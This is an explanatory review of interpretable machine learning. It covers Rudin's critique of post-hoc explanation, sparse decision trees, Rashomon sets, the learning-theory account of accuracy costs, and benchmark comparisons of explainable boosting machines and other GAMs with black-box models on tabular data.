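# What interpretability costs in systems designed to be explainable: accuracy, plan quality and human checking

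## What does it mean to build a system to be explainable?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research on AI systems whose outputs people can understand and check. Most current AI systems are built with machine learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. The resulting model may be very accurate, but it may also contain millions or billions of numbers, and a person cannot learn by reading them why the model rejected one loan application and accepted another. Researchers call such a model a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also uses the term for a formula that its owner keeps secret, even if the formula is simple.

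A system is interpretable by design when people can read the computation that produces its output, with no separate explanation added afterwards. Rudin's example is a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release from custody. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Florida, but a defence lawyer can apply them without a computer. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use for the same purpose, needs more than 130 factors. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS questionnaires will contain a mistake.

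The alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which someone trains an opaque model in the usual way and then uses another method to explain its output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes some methods that change the inputs slightly and record how the output changes. Others fit a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, or highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output.

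### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that nobody should rely on post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model will do. Such an explanation is usually a simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin reasons that if the imitation were perfect, the simpler model would give the same answers and the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that people still need alongside the black box must therefore be wrong for some inputs. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. It is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a person who does not know which cases those are has little reason to trust the explanation or the original model.

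Even when an explanatory model gives the same answers as the original, it may do so for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. The objection does not prove that COMPAS does not use race, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) still called its dependence on race unclear. This problem is arguably more serious than differing answers, because comparing the two models' answers for the same person does not reveal a difference in reasons.

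The argument is weaker against explanations that are not meant to stand in for the whole model. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that they would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. That statement can be exactly true of a black box, and the bank can test it by rerunning the model with the lower debt. Rudin replies that such statements give too little information for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse the decision may differ from person to person.

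More recent work examines when post-hoc explanations are informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation of a single prediction as informative only if it rules out some model that the prediction alone left possible. By this standard, common methods are uninformative unless one already knows something about the model, and the paper conjectures that only simple models admit useful explanations at every point. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the milder position that post-hoc methods can succeed, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will, because it rewards accurate prediction without tying predictions to variables that people could read.

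Post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, so it does not reduce predictive performance, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. It is also the only way people explain their own decisions. Lipton adds that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading, especially when their designers aim to satisfy the listener. Even an interpretable model does not remove the need for explanation, because, as *GFGE* (2026) notes, someone must still communicate the relevant result to the person who needs it.

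### Penalties, constraints and the frontier

To build an interpretable model, a designer has to turn "readable" into something that an algorithm can work with. There is no general recipe. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field of use, that help people understand it. They write the usual training problem as a search for the model *f* that minimises

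average loss(*f*) + *C* × InterpretabilityPenalty(*f*), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(*f*).

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The interpretability penalty counts against a model for being complex or for departing from what people understand, and the number *C* sets how heavily it counts. The interpretability constraint is a hard limit on the models, concepts or operations that the system may use, and it excludes any model that breaks it, however accurate.

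Decision trees show the difference. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a case, and each path through them ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. Rudin frames training such models as minimising the error plus λ times the size, where λ (lambda) plays the role of *C*. Suppose only three trees are available for some task, with 2, 8 and 50 leaves, and they misclassify 20%, 14% and 12% of cases respectively.

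| Tree | Error | Error + λ × leaves, λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 leaves | 0.20 | 0.2002 | 0.21 | **0.24** |
| 8 leaves | 0.14 | 0.1408 | **0.18** | 0.30 |
| 50 leaves | 0.12 | **0.1250** | 0.37 | 1.12 |

At λ = 0.0001 the penalty per leaf is very small, and the 50-leaf tree has the lowest total. At 0.005 the 8-leaf tree has the lowest total, and at 0.02 the 2-leaf tree does. Rudin explains λ as the amount of error one would accept to make the model one unit smaller. Going from 8 leaves to 2 adds six percentage points of error, or one point per leaf removed, so the 2-leaf tree has the lowest total only when λ exceeds 0.01. Going from 50 leaves to 8 adds only about a twentieth of a point per leaf removed.

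With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to decide how much accuracy a leaf is worth. If the designer allows at most 10 leaves, the 50-leaf tree is ruled out, and the 8-leaf tree is the more accurate of the two that remain. In practice, the choice between a constraint and a penalty depends on what the designer knows beforehand. A hospital that wants a tree to fit on a card knows the size it can accept and will learn afterwards how much accuracy it loses. A designer who uses a penalty decides how much accuracy a leaf is worth and then finds out how large the tree will be. Researchers use both methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of ordinary decision trees and also tests GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the tree with the best combination of error and number of leaves.

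None of the three trees is both smaller and more accurate than another. Together they form a performance-interpretability frontier, the set of systems that cannot become more interpretable without losing performance, or perform better without becoming less interpretable. A tree with 20 leaves and an error of 0.15 would not be on this frontier, because the 8-leaf tree is smaller and more accurate. With an error of 0.138, the 20-leaf tree would be on the frontier, but no value of λ would select it, because any λ low enough for it to score better than the 8-leaf tree would give the 50-leaf tree an even better score. Choosing the most accurate tree with at most 20 leaves would select it.

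Real systems often fall short of the frontier because the training algorithm didn't find a better model. Rudin and colleagues give an example from a standard test problem called Monk 2. CART, an algorithm from 1984, produced a 16-leaf tree that classifies 69% of new cases correctly, while GOSDT found a 9-leaf tree that classifies 73% correctly. Anyone who compared the CART tree with a black box would overstate how much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model.

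The trade-off between interpretability and capability can also change. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which most of the connections between units are zero. Removing more connections made the models easier to interpret but less capable, while enlarging a model with the number of connections fixed made it both easier to interpret and more capable. They measured a trade-off in these models, whereas Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must always conflict, partly because the models whose error is within a small margin of the best, called the Rashomon set, may well include a readable one.

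### Plans and policies

Some AI systems, such as planners, choose actions instead of making predictions. A planner begins with a state, which is a description of the facts at a given moment, for example that the robot is in the hall and the parcel is in the store room. An operator is an action the planner can use. Its description lists the preconditions that must hold before the action, the effects that hold after it, and its cost. A plan is a sequence of operators that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds, and its cost is usually the sum of its operators' costs. The operators, starting state, goal and costs make up the planning model.

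A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in every state. If somebody locks the store room, a robot with a policy already has an action to take, while one following a fixed plan has to plan again.

Penalties and constraints also apply to planning. A designer can penalize a plan for each step that an observer would find strange, or forbid operators that no person has validated. If the fastest plan takes ten minutes and the fastest permitted plan takes twelve, making the plan interpretable adds two minutes.

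With plans, however, a person may understand every step and still be baffled by the whole. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) attributes this to a mismatch between the agent's model of the task and the model the observer thinks the agent has. This can happen even when the agent has made no mistake, and the book notes that people would also be surprised if a toddler made the best move in a game of chess.

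### What people do when they check a system

"Checking" a system can mean several things, and a person who is good at one of them may be bad at another.

One way to judge whether a system is explainable is to see whether people can predict its output. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim propose testing whether human participants can predict the output. The right answer in their test is whatever the system outputs, even if that output is false. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) adds a related task, in which participants judge whether a recommendation is consistent with the explanation and the inputs. Both tasks measure whether people understand the system,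 not whether the system is right.

A person can change the input of any black box, but in a system whose intermediate steps have a meaning, they can also change a step and learn from the result. Some image classifiers have a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named concepts that the prediction must pass through. A birdwatcher who sees that the classifier has wrongly registered a black wing can correct that concept and see whether the predicted species changes. Gao and colleagues did something similar inside their language models. They identified the small group of units that seemed to perform a task and froze all the others at their average values, and the model could still do the task. When they froze only the small group, performance collapsed.

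Finally, a person may look for an error, which means comparing the system with the world. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Someone could predict this model's output perfectly and still miss the problem, because noticing it takes some knowledge of medicine. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) even found that people who could see a model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes.

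### Why size and concept accuracy are only proxies

Testing these abilities requires experiments with people, which are slow and expensive. Most studies therefore report a quantity that a computer can calculate, such as the number of leaves, the share of connections that are zero, or the accuracy of the concepts. Doshi-Velez and Kim call such quantities proxies and consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

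A decision tree with fewer leaves may be harder to use when a person wants to predict its output for one patient, because the person follows a single path and ignores the rest. A well-balanced tree with 50 leaves needs at most six questions, while a lopsided tree with 8 leaves can need seven. Lipton argues more broadly that a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

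Different proxies also favour different models. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, trained hundreds of trees on each of several datasets and ranked them by number of nodes, average path length and number of inputs used. The best tree by one measure could rank far down by another. When they searched for the trees that people could work through fastest, they were led to trees with short paths and few nodes on mushroom data, but to trees with few inputs on census data. They also cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones. Gao and colleagues, who count the connections in the part of a network that performs a task, write that this count "is only a proxy for interpretability". It took a researcher about a day to find out what each of three such parts did.

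Concept accuracy can be misleading when most concepts are absent from a typical example. In a widely used collection of bird photographs, annotators marked which of 312 attributes each bird shows, and a typical bird has about 30. A model that marked every attribute absent would therefore be right about 90% of the time. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) compared bottleneck models on these photographs. Two of the models each identified the species correctly in about 70% of cases and left roughly 96% of the attributes switched off, and their concept accuracies were similar, at 87% and 90%. A person would read the attributes a model switches on as the reasons for its prediction, but the annotators' labels confirmed 53% of these attributes in one model and only 20% in the other.

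## Why should interpretability cost performance, and when does it cost nothing?

A designer who insists on an interpretable model excludes some of the models that a training algorithm could otherwise have chosen. If the best model is among them, performance suffers. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, state this argument formally without having to define interpretability. They assume only that someone has judged each model in a class *H* to be interpretable or not. The interpretable models then form a smaller class *I*. Let *R*(*h*) stand for the true error of a model *h*, which is the probability that it misclassifies a new case. Then

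lowest *R*(*h*) in *I* ≥ lowest *R*(*h*) in *H*,

because every model in *I* also belongs to *H*. If the best tree of any size misclassifies 12% of new cases, no tree with at most ten leaves can do better.

An interpretable model can be as accurate as the best model overall. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) therefore uses the word "trade-off" only when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and measures the trade-off by the accuracy lost.

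Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, argue that making a model more interpretable reduces its expressivity, the range of functions it can fit. Newton's law of gravity has one free parameter and is easy to understand, but it fits only one kind of pattern. A large neural network can fit patterns that nobody could have written down beforehand. Gambhir and colleagues still think the best choice in science is often the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough. On this view, a more interpretable model always gives up expressivity, but it loses accuracy only if the task needs a function it cannot express.

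### Approximation error and estimation error

The inequality compares the best model in each class, but training may not find either one, because it uses a limited sample of cases and the model that fits the sample best may not have the lowest true error. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore divide a trained model's true error into approximation error, which is the true error of the best model in the class, and estimation error, which is how much worse the trained model is than that best model. Restricting the class can never reduce the approximation error, but it may well reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the sample by luck.

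Suppose that the best model of any kind misclassifies 10% of new cases and the best interpretable one 12%. The outcome could then depend on the size of the sample:

| Sample | Class | Approximation error | Estimation error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | All models | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Small | Interpretable models | 12% | 3% | **15%** |
| Large | All models | 10% | 1% | **11%** |
| Large | Interpretable models | 12% | 0.4% | 12.4% |

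These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that learning theory predicts. If the algorithm picks the model with the lowest error on the sample, the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between sample error and true error for any model in the class. That gap shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of training cases and *d* is the VC dimension, so four times as much data halves it. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. More data therefore reduces the benefit of restricting the class, but doesn't reduce any approximation error that the restriction adds.

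Even on a small sample, restricting the model class may not help. The theory gives an upper bound on the estimation error, and a smaller bound does not always mean a smaller error. Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that the gap can shrink much faster, in proportion to *d*/*m*, when the larger class contains a nearly perfect model. If the interpretable class contains no such model, it may have both the higher approximation error and the higher estimation error.

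All of this assumes that both models learn from the same data. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues deny that there is scientific evidence for a general trade-off "when one considers the full data science process", in which people also clean the data and revise their goals. Rudin described such a case to Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. She was using machine learning to decide which parts of New York's power grid needed repair, and black boxes gave suggestions that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose above that of the black boxes. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't contradict the restricted-class argument, because a black box trained on the corrected data might have done better still.

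### A case where the restriction costs a lot

A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up one learned curve per input. People can read it one curve at a time, but in its basic form it can't represent an effect that depends on two inputs together. The standard example is exclusive or, as when two drugs, A and B, each cure a patient when taken alone but cancel each other out when taken together. A 1 in the table means the patient takes the drug or recovers, and the four combinations of taking or not taking each drug are equally common.

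| A | B | Recovery | Fitted additive model | Rule: A + B ≥ 1 | A + B − 2AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the patients who take drug A recover, and so do half of those who don't. The same is true of drug B. Knowing about either drug alone doesn't help predict recovery, so an additive model fitted with the usual squared or logarithmic loss outputs 0.5 for everyone. Rounding that output up or down gives the correct prediction for half of the patients.

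A better additive rule predicts recovery whenever A + B is at least 1, and it is right in three cases out of four. No additive rule can get all four right, because the scores for "neither drug" and "both drugs" must add up to the same total as the scores for "A only" and "B only". A perfect rule would need the first pair to lie below the cut-off and the second pair above it, so their totals would differ. This is approximation error, so more data would not help.

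Adding just one term, −2AB, would make the additive model right every time. A depth-two decision tree that splits on drug A and then on drug B is also always right. Both models are easy to read, so the lost accuracy here comes from excluding interactions, not from requiring an interpretable model. The algorithm used to build a model can also reduce accuracy. An algorithm that adds splits to a tree one at a time, and stops when no single split improves the predictions, would not add any splits here.

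### Many good models

The case against a general cost of interpretability starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO, on which seven kinds of model had similar accuracy but relied on different information. Scrambling one input, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the loss by 18% for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, but by only 2% for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs. Logistic regression depended far more on how heavily borrowers were using their revolving credit.

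Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class *F* as

{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ },

where *L* is the average loss on the training data, *f*\* is the model in *F* with the lowest average loss, and θ (theta) is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model misclassifies 20% of the training cases and θ is 0.05, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 25%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of *F* that belongs to the set.

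Semenova and colleagues prove that a large Rashomon set contains simple models under two conditions. Every good model must have a simple model within some distance δ (delta) of it, where distance measures how much the outputs of two models differ. The loss must also be smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses. The proof treats models as points in a space and fills the Rashomon set with as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as will fit. The centre of each ball is a good model, so each ball also contains a simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls. Without smoothness, the models around a good one might be bad, and the set might not have room for any balls.

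If the closeness condition holds and a change of one unit in a model's outputs changes the loss by at most *K*, the simple model nearest to the best one has a loss at most *K* × δ higher, whatever the size of the Rashomon set. Additive models fail the condition in the two-drug example, where the nearest additive function is off by 0.5 for every patient. Semenova and colleagues say that people can check closeness for some model classes, but that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

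They also have a theorem that replaces the assumptions of closeness and smoothness with the assumption that at least one simple model has a true error close to the lowest in the complex class. Nobody can check this directly because true errors are unknown. To see how likely it is, they suppose that the simple class is a random sample from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 is enough for the theorem's guarantee to hold with 99% probability.

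Semenova and colleagues admit that this example is artificial, and their measurements support this. For decision trees of depth seven, they consider a Rashomon ratio of around 10⁻³⁷ per cent large. A random sample would then need more than 10³⁹ trees to have a 99% chance of including a good one, so luck cannot explain why small trees often do well on real data.

Their experiments compared five standard algorithms on 38 data sets. Where the Rashomon ratio was largest, the algorithms' results on the training data were within about five percentage points of each other. The researchers suggest running several ordinary algorithms before searching for an interpretable model. If the results are similar, the search is more likely to succeed.

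### Noise and simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose that so many data sets have many good models because of label noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes a model has to predict. For example, two people of the same age and with the same criminal record may behave differently after release because one of them finds a job.

Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of cases, and noise then flips each label with a probability of 20%. The model's error rises to 26%. The variance of its loss, which is error × (1 − error) when each prediction is either right or wrong, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. A higher variance makes the error on a sample a less reliable guide to the true error. Semenova and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between the two. The limit's main term grows with the square root of the variance, so in this example it rises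 by nearly half. Analysts notice the gap when they test a model on held-out data, and they switch to a simpler class of models to reduce it. A larger share of the models in that class is close to the best, so an even simpler model may do about as well.

Some of these steps have firmer support than others. Semenova and colleagues prove that variance rises under several kinds of noise. The switch to a simpler class is an assumption about how analysts behave, although it agrees with a simulation on four data sets, in which the tree depth that did best on held-back data fell as noise increased. For the last step, they prove that the Rashomon ratio is higher for trees of depth *d* than for trees of depth *d* + 1, but only under these conditions:

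- All inputs are binary, and there are fewer than 2 to the power 2^*d* of them. That means fewer than 16 inputs for *d* = 2 and fewer than 256 for *d* = 3.
- In every good tree, each leaf classifies more training cases correctly than incorrectly, by a margin of at least θ times the size of the whole training set.
- At least *d* of the inputs are so uninformative that no tree using only those inputs is good.

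Semenova and colleagues consider the conditions on leaves and uninformative inputs realistic, and found the predicted pattern in 19 data sets. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

The two-drug example shows the limits of the argument. If noise flips every label with the same probability ρ (rho), the difference in true error between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. Without noise, the depth-two tree is right for all patients and the additive rule for 75%. If noise flips 10% of the labels, the tree is right for 90% and the rule for 70%. If it flips 40%, the figures are 60% and 55%, and with θ at 0.05 the additive rule just qualifies for the Rashomon set. An analyst with a small sample might not be able to tell which model is better, but the tree is still better by five percentage points, and a large enough sample would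 show this.

Rudin states the conclusion more strongly than the theorems support. She told Scallan that her group has results showing that, when data are noisy, "simple models will perform as well as more complex models" under very general conditions. In 2024 Rudin and colleagues wrote that one can tell whether a large Rashomon set will exist "by knowing only that noise is present". In the theorems, it also matters how much noise there is, how much data the analyst has, and what the simple models can express. Rudin's claim that data on loans and criminal risk are too noisy to support complex models is more specific, and benchmarks can test it.

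### Finding the simple model

A good simple model may exist but be very hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the readable form itself causes the difficulty. The rule consists of three short lists of conditions, and the answer is yes if every condition on at least one list holds. A person could easily apply such a rule. But unless two classes of computational problems called RP and NP are the same, no algorithm can reliably learn rules in this form in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs.

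The problem becomes tractable if the algorithm may instead write the same rule as one long list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition has the form "*u* or *v* or *w*", with one part from each of the original lists. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the algorithm has 64,000 such conditions to consider, and the list it produces may be too long for anyone to read. The readable version would have been exactly as accurate, so insisting on it adds no approximation error, but finding it takes more computation.

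Finding the best decision tree is also computationally hard. The problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues reported that the best methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes, and that the running time often grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Newer versions take their candidate questions from boosted trees, which leaves far fewer trees to search. By 2024 Rudin and colleagues could find a seven-leaf tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds. For most problems of reasonable size, they could also list or sample the whole Rashomon set of small trees or additive models within minutes, although this takes much more computation than finding a single model. Computation is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer a black box for many tabular datasets.

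### Images and other data without noise

Rudin and colleagues limit their 2024 argument to tabular data with noisy outcomes. In tabular data, each column means something by itself, such as a person's age or number of past strokes. They concede that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. A simple model that imitates a black box usually loses accuracy for the same reason, because the black box's answers contain no noise. Many image tasks are similar. People rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat, but nobody can write a short rule that decides it from pixel brightness.

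Using a simpler model doesn't always reduce accuracy, even when the data has no noise. Almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the digits are easy to separate.

In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage over other methods for images, sound and text, but hold that interpretable neural networks can match opaque ones. "Interpretable" has a different meaning for these networks, because a person can follow some intermediate steps, such as a comparison between part of an image and part of an earlier example, but cannot work through the whole calculation. Interpretable networks may also lose accuracy in ways that opaque ones don't, for instance when a list of concepts leaves out information needed for the prediction.

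Rudin's recent example from medical imaging suggests a small loss of performance. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on her April keynote, describes a black box that predicts breast cancer from mammograms years in advance. Rudin's team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and built a much simpler model that compares the two sides explicitly. The simpler model performed "nearly as well". A hospital might gladly accept slightly worse predictions in return for seeing where the risk lies.

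### The philosophers' dispute

Many philosophers of machine learning take the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as given and ask how people should make it. A hospital may have to choose between a more accurate model and one that its doctors can check. On the usual view, that choice requires a moral judgement about how to weigh missed diagnoses against weaker human oversight.

Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, reply that the hospital may not face such a choice. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general, though there is a proof that certain statistical standards of fairness conflict with each other. They doubt that a proof for accuracy and interpretability would be easy to find, because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition. The inequality that Dziugaite and colleagues use is not such a proof, since it also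 holds when the restriction doesn't reduce accuracy.

According to Grote and Buchholz, there is a genuine trade-off between interpretability and accuracy only if people can't have both and neither option is clearly better overall. People can have both where an accurate simple model exists. Grote and Buchholz accept Rudin's argument that such models exist for structured data, but add that machine learning brings its largest benefits on data without such structure.

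Grote and Buchholz also describe cases in which one option is clearly better. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very hard to interpret. Researchers can test its predictions as hypotheses in the laboratory, so for now accuracy matters more to them than understanding the model. They conclude that there is no genuine trade-off here. That is correct by their definition, but the researchers still get accurate shapes without learning from the model why proteins fold as they do.

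## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict is strongest for tabular data, where researchers have tested it many times. They usually compare interpretable models with neural networks or boosted trees (built by programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM). On average, the best interpretable models, such as generalized additive models (GAMs), do about as well as boosted trees. Models that would fit on a card, such as small decision trees, often do worse, so how much accuracy is lost depends a great deal on how simple the model has to be.

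### Optimal sparse decision trees

Most algorithms that build decision trees are greedy. They pick the question that improves the predictions most, then the best question for each resulting group, and never reconsider. GOSDT (generalised and scalable optimal sparse decision trees), which Lin, Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares whole trees instead. It looks for the tree with the lowest value of

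(misclassified training cases ÷ all training cases) + λ × number of leaves.

With 1,000 training cases and λ at 0.01, each leaf adds the same penalty as ten errors, so splitting one leaf into two is worthwhile only if it corrects more than ten errors. A subtree that replaces one leaf with four must correct more than thirty. In the two-drug example, where a greedy algorithm may not split at all, the four-leaf tree corrects 500 errors among 1,000 patients and adds a penalty equal to 30 errors, so GOSDT would choose it.

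There are far too many possible trees to score one by one, but the penalty lets the algorithm rule out most of them without scoring them. The designer first turns each input into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 50. Suppose a leaf misclassifies eight of the 1,000 cases. Splitting it could correct at most eight errors but would add a penalty equal to at least ten, so the algorithm never splits it. The algorithm also keeps track of the best total so far and abandons any unfinished tree that can no longer beat it. Finally, it finds the best subtree for each group of cases only once, because a group such as smokers over 50 is the same whichever question comes first.

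If the search finishes, no tree made from these questions has a lower total on the training data. The guarantee does not cover new cases or trees that use questions the designer left out.

### Generalised additive models and explainable boosting machines

Many recent GAMs have terms for a few pairs of inputs as well as one curve per input, which gives the formula

g(E[*y*]) = β + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ).

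Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome for a case, β is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one input, and each *f*ⱼₖ is a table of values for a pair of inputs. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, that scale is usually the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a bank uses such a model to predict whether borrowers will default. Anyone with the curves and a calculator can check a prediction. The baseline is −2.0. One applicant's income adds 0.3, heavy use of revolving credit adds 1.1, and the pair term for income and credit use subtracts 0.1. The total is −0.7, which corresponds to a 33% probability of default. Without the 1.1 from credit use, the total would be −1.8 and the probability 14%.

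The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, has been the most accurate GAM in several recent comparisons. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, a 2026 paper, describes it as a GAM that combines boosted trees with an algorithm called FAST, which selects the pair terms. The training works roughly as follows:

1. The program divides the range of each numeric input into bins and starts with flat curves.
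2. It fits a very small decision tree to the current errors, allowing the tree to use only the first input, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve. It then does the same for the second input, and so on through all the inputs, many times over.
3. It holds the curves fixed while FAST estimates how much of the remaining error a term for each pair of inputs could remove. The program keeps the best few pairs and fits their tables in the same gradual way.
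4. It repeats the process on different samples of the training data and averages the results.

XGBoost also adds up many small trees, but each tree may use several inputs, so the trees do not combine into one curve per input. Each tree in an EBM uses only one input, so the trees for that input add up to a single curve, and the finished model is a set of lookup tables. Training adjusts each input in turn, in small steps, which keeps it from giving all the credit to whichever of two related inputs comes first.

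An EBM with a pair term for drugs A and B could solve the two-drug example if FAST selects the pair. Krishnamoorthy argues in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) that FAST may give low priority to pairs whose inputs predict little individually. His method scores pairs by how much more information the two inputs provide together than separately, and it beat EBMs on data sets with strong interactions of this kind.

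### How GAMs compare with black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every model, which took 68,500 runs. Poorly tuned black boxes would have made the interpretable models look better by comparison. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reached the same conclusion with five GAMs and six standard models.

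"No strict trade-off" means only that a more interpretable model isn't always less accurate. Interpretable models could still be slightly less accurate on average, or much less accurate on some data sets.

Across 24 real data sets and 16 artificial ones, Krishnamoorthy found that his own method's mean AUC was within 1.4 percentage points of that of tuned boosted trees, and that EBMs did slightly better than his method. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. On average, EBMs therefore put at most about 140 more of every 10,000 such pairs in the wrong order than boosted trees did. The loss could be much larger on data where an effect depends on three or more inputs at once, because an EBM's curves and pair terms cannot represent it.

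On some data, EBMs predict better than less interpretable models. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, published in 2025, found that an EBM with pair terms predicted the size of claims slightly better than XGBoost and several other models. The difference from XGBoost was statistically significant. The cost of a car accident depends heavily on chance, so this result fits the argument that noisy data favour simpler models.

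*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) covers 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on the same data, 430 data sets in all. Neither kind performed consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger data sets and on those with more inputs, but this advantage shrank over time.

The review is weaker evidence than its size suggests. About a third of the networks whose size the papers reported had six parameters or fewer, not counting the input layer. Networks that small can hardly fit complicated patterns. The results also depended heavily on who made the comparison. After Doohan and colleagues allowed for sample size, subject area and other recorded differences, 97% of the remaining variation in relative AUC was between papers and only 3% was between data sets in the same paper. Some research teams may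 have been better at building one kind of model.

Black boxes have also improved. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained on large numbers of artificial tables. It makes predictions for a new table by taking the training cases as input, with no further training. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, compared it with five other models on regression tasks, in which the outcome is a number. Each data set had fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten inputs. They ranked the six models on each data set by average absolute error and then averaged the ranks:

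| Model | Type | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Black box | 1.63 |
| EBM | Interpretable | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | Black box | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | Interpretable | 4.33 |
| PyGAM | Interpretable | 4.65 |
| Decision tree | Interpretable | 4.78 |

The EBM ranked above XGBoost but not TabPFN, so a study whose only black-box models are boosted trees may understate how much accuracy interpretable models lose today. However, the ranks do not show how large the differences in error were. PyGAM, another program for fitting GAMs, did worse than linear regression even though Jia and colleagues gave it the same interaction terms as the EBM, so the way a GAM is fitted evidently matters as much as its form.

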